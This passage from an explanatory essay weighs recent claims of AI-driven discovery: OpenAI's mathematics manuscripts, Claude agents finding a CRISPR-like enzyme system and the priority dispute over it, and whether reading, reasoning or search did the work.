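Even a correct proof may teach mathematicians little if they can't follow it. Information Age describes a mathematician who looked up the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician, found that the manuscripts he looked at were better at citing other people's work, and Michael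 Douglas of Harvard thought their release began a new era.

Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had come up with these itself, which bears directly on Wolf's objection. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this, and it has not published the prompts, so the best evidence on whether a model can ask good questions is still private.

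### A disputed enzyme

Anthropic announced a discovery in biology two weeks before OpenAI released its manuscripts. Anthropic had asked Claude to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses.

Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked through a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for 21.5 hours without human help, using 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents could start new tasks. They found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

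An agent made the discovery during a side task. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The evenly spaced repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, too.

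Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory and found that the virus copies the repeats into short, distinct RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, or that it does anything with these RNAs. Nobody knows what the system is for. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that researchers had already identified the enzyme in an unusually large virus. Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and a second gene beside the enzyme's.

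Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing and that his group had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)). He told CNN that the two were "essentially the same finding" and not just work on a similar system (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

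Some of what the Copenhagen group typed might have ended up in Claude's training data, in which case something the agent had already read may have helped it. Or Claude might have found the repeats independently. That is quite plausible, because they are in a public database and an agent that reads the right stretch of DNA can see them. Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that a team at Stanford had also just described a comparable but distinct system.

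If Mestre is right, his group made the finding first. But he says he used Claude extensively for his doctoral research, so the group may also have needed a widely read machine to make it. The clearest advantage of Anthropic's search was its speed. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do the same search.

### Reading, reasoning and search

The abilities behind these results overlap, since a model can't reason about a problem without having read something about it. But it is usually possible to tell which ability contributed most to each result.

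| Case | Ability that did most of the work | Was the result already known? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist on DNA that borrows tails | Reading within one field | Yes, but unpublished, and the pieces were in print |
| Robin on macular degeneration | Reading, followed by experiments that people carried out | Partly; scientists had studied related drugs |
| Solutions to ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | Broad reading | Yes, in published papers |
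| The 1946 Erdős problem | Reasoning | No |
| Astra's ten results | Reasoning, with ideas from recent papers | No, but two used others' ideas without proper credit |
| The 722 manuscripts | Reasoning, on thousands of problems | Mostly not, as far as anyone has checked |
| The enzyme system | Search through a database | Yes, according to the Copenhagen group |

Cowen's joke has held up better than he expected, since in nearly every case the discovery came when somebody asked for it, often thousands of times. But the model's ability also mattered. In October 2025 people were already asking models about Erdős problems, and they mostly got old papers. Within a year, newer models were solving such problems themselves.

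The difficulty of combining separately learned facts seems to matter less than it did. Models that write out their reasoning for hours can recall one theorem, work out what it implies and then look for another that applies. But the maths results are only weak evidence that models can now make connections like Swanson's, because a mathematical problem narrows down which theorems might be relevant, and nothing about Raynaud's syndrome suggests fish oil in the same way.

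A model whose parameters are fixed can write down its intermediate results and read them again, which over a few hours or days serves much the same purpose as learning. Gwern compared such a model to a person with amnesia and argued that it can't get far beyond what it already knows, which now looks too pessimistic. He may still be right about unprompted thought. The agent that noticed the repeats came closest to that, because nobody had told it to look for them, but it was already searching for strange enzymes.

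Somebody could try Gwern's program on a large scale fairly cheaply. If a model spent 2,000 tokens on each of the 50 million pairs of specialties from the earlier example, it would use 100 billion tokens, about 460 times as many as the enzyme search. That would cost $1 million at $10 per million tokens. In the earlier example, testing the resulting leads in small trials would have cost about $100 billion. The $1 million assumes one idea per pair. Two specialties could be connected in many ways, but even a thousand ideas per pair would cost only $1 billion to generate.

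The cases best fit the view that the difficulty of testing holds back discovery. Models have produced hundreds of results in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof in minutes, but only a few preliminary ones in biology, where testing requires growing cells. Another reason for the difference is that developers can train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, so models have become better at mathematics than at biology. Even in mathematics, checking can be difficult. When OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems set by mathematicians in February 2026, it said that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review" (OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)). For the 722 manuscripts, there are too few people who can read them.

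Recent results weaken Wolf's argument less than they may seem to. He wrote that models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and some of the results since then probably count against that. But he had predicted impressive proofs, and most of these answered questions that people had already posed. The agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues also did better at carrying out research than at judging which of their ideas deserved more work. King regards inventing new concepts, which programs have attempted since the 1970s, as an unsolved challenge. If OpenAI's model turns out to have chosen some of its own problems, and mathematicians find those problems interesting, Wolf's objection will be much harder to defend.

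It is harder to say how much of this came from breadth. OpenAI's model worked on algebra, geometry, number theory, logic and computer science, and no living mathematician could do research in all of them. But a team with one very good specialist in each subject could have done so. Breadth itself would be the cause only if individual results depended on knowledge from fields that specialists don't usually combine. None of the cases clearly depends on such a combination, as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's did, though some of the 722 manuscripts may.

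Two tests could show whether training on material outside mathematics helped the model. Uzzi and colleagues measured how unusual a paper's combinations were from the journals in its reference list, and the same method would work on the manuscripts, as long as the model cited what it used. A more direct test would be to train two models in the same way, one on everything and the other on mathematics alone, and give them the same 4,000 problems. If the mathematics-only model solved nearly as many, the other material would have contributed very little. In a somewhat similar experiment, a tiny model trained only on neuroscience papers predicted neuroscience results about as well as human experts.
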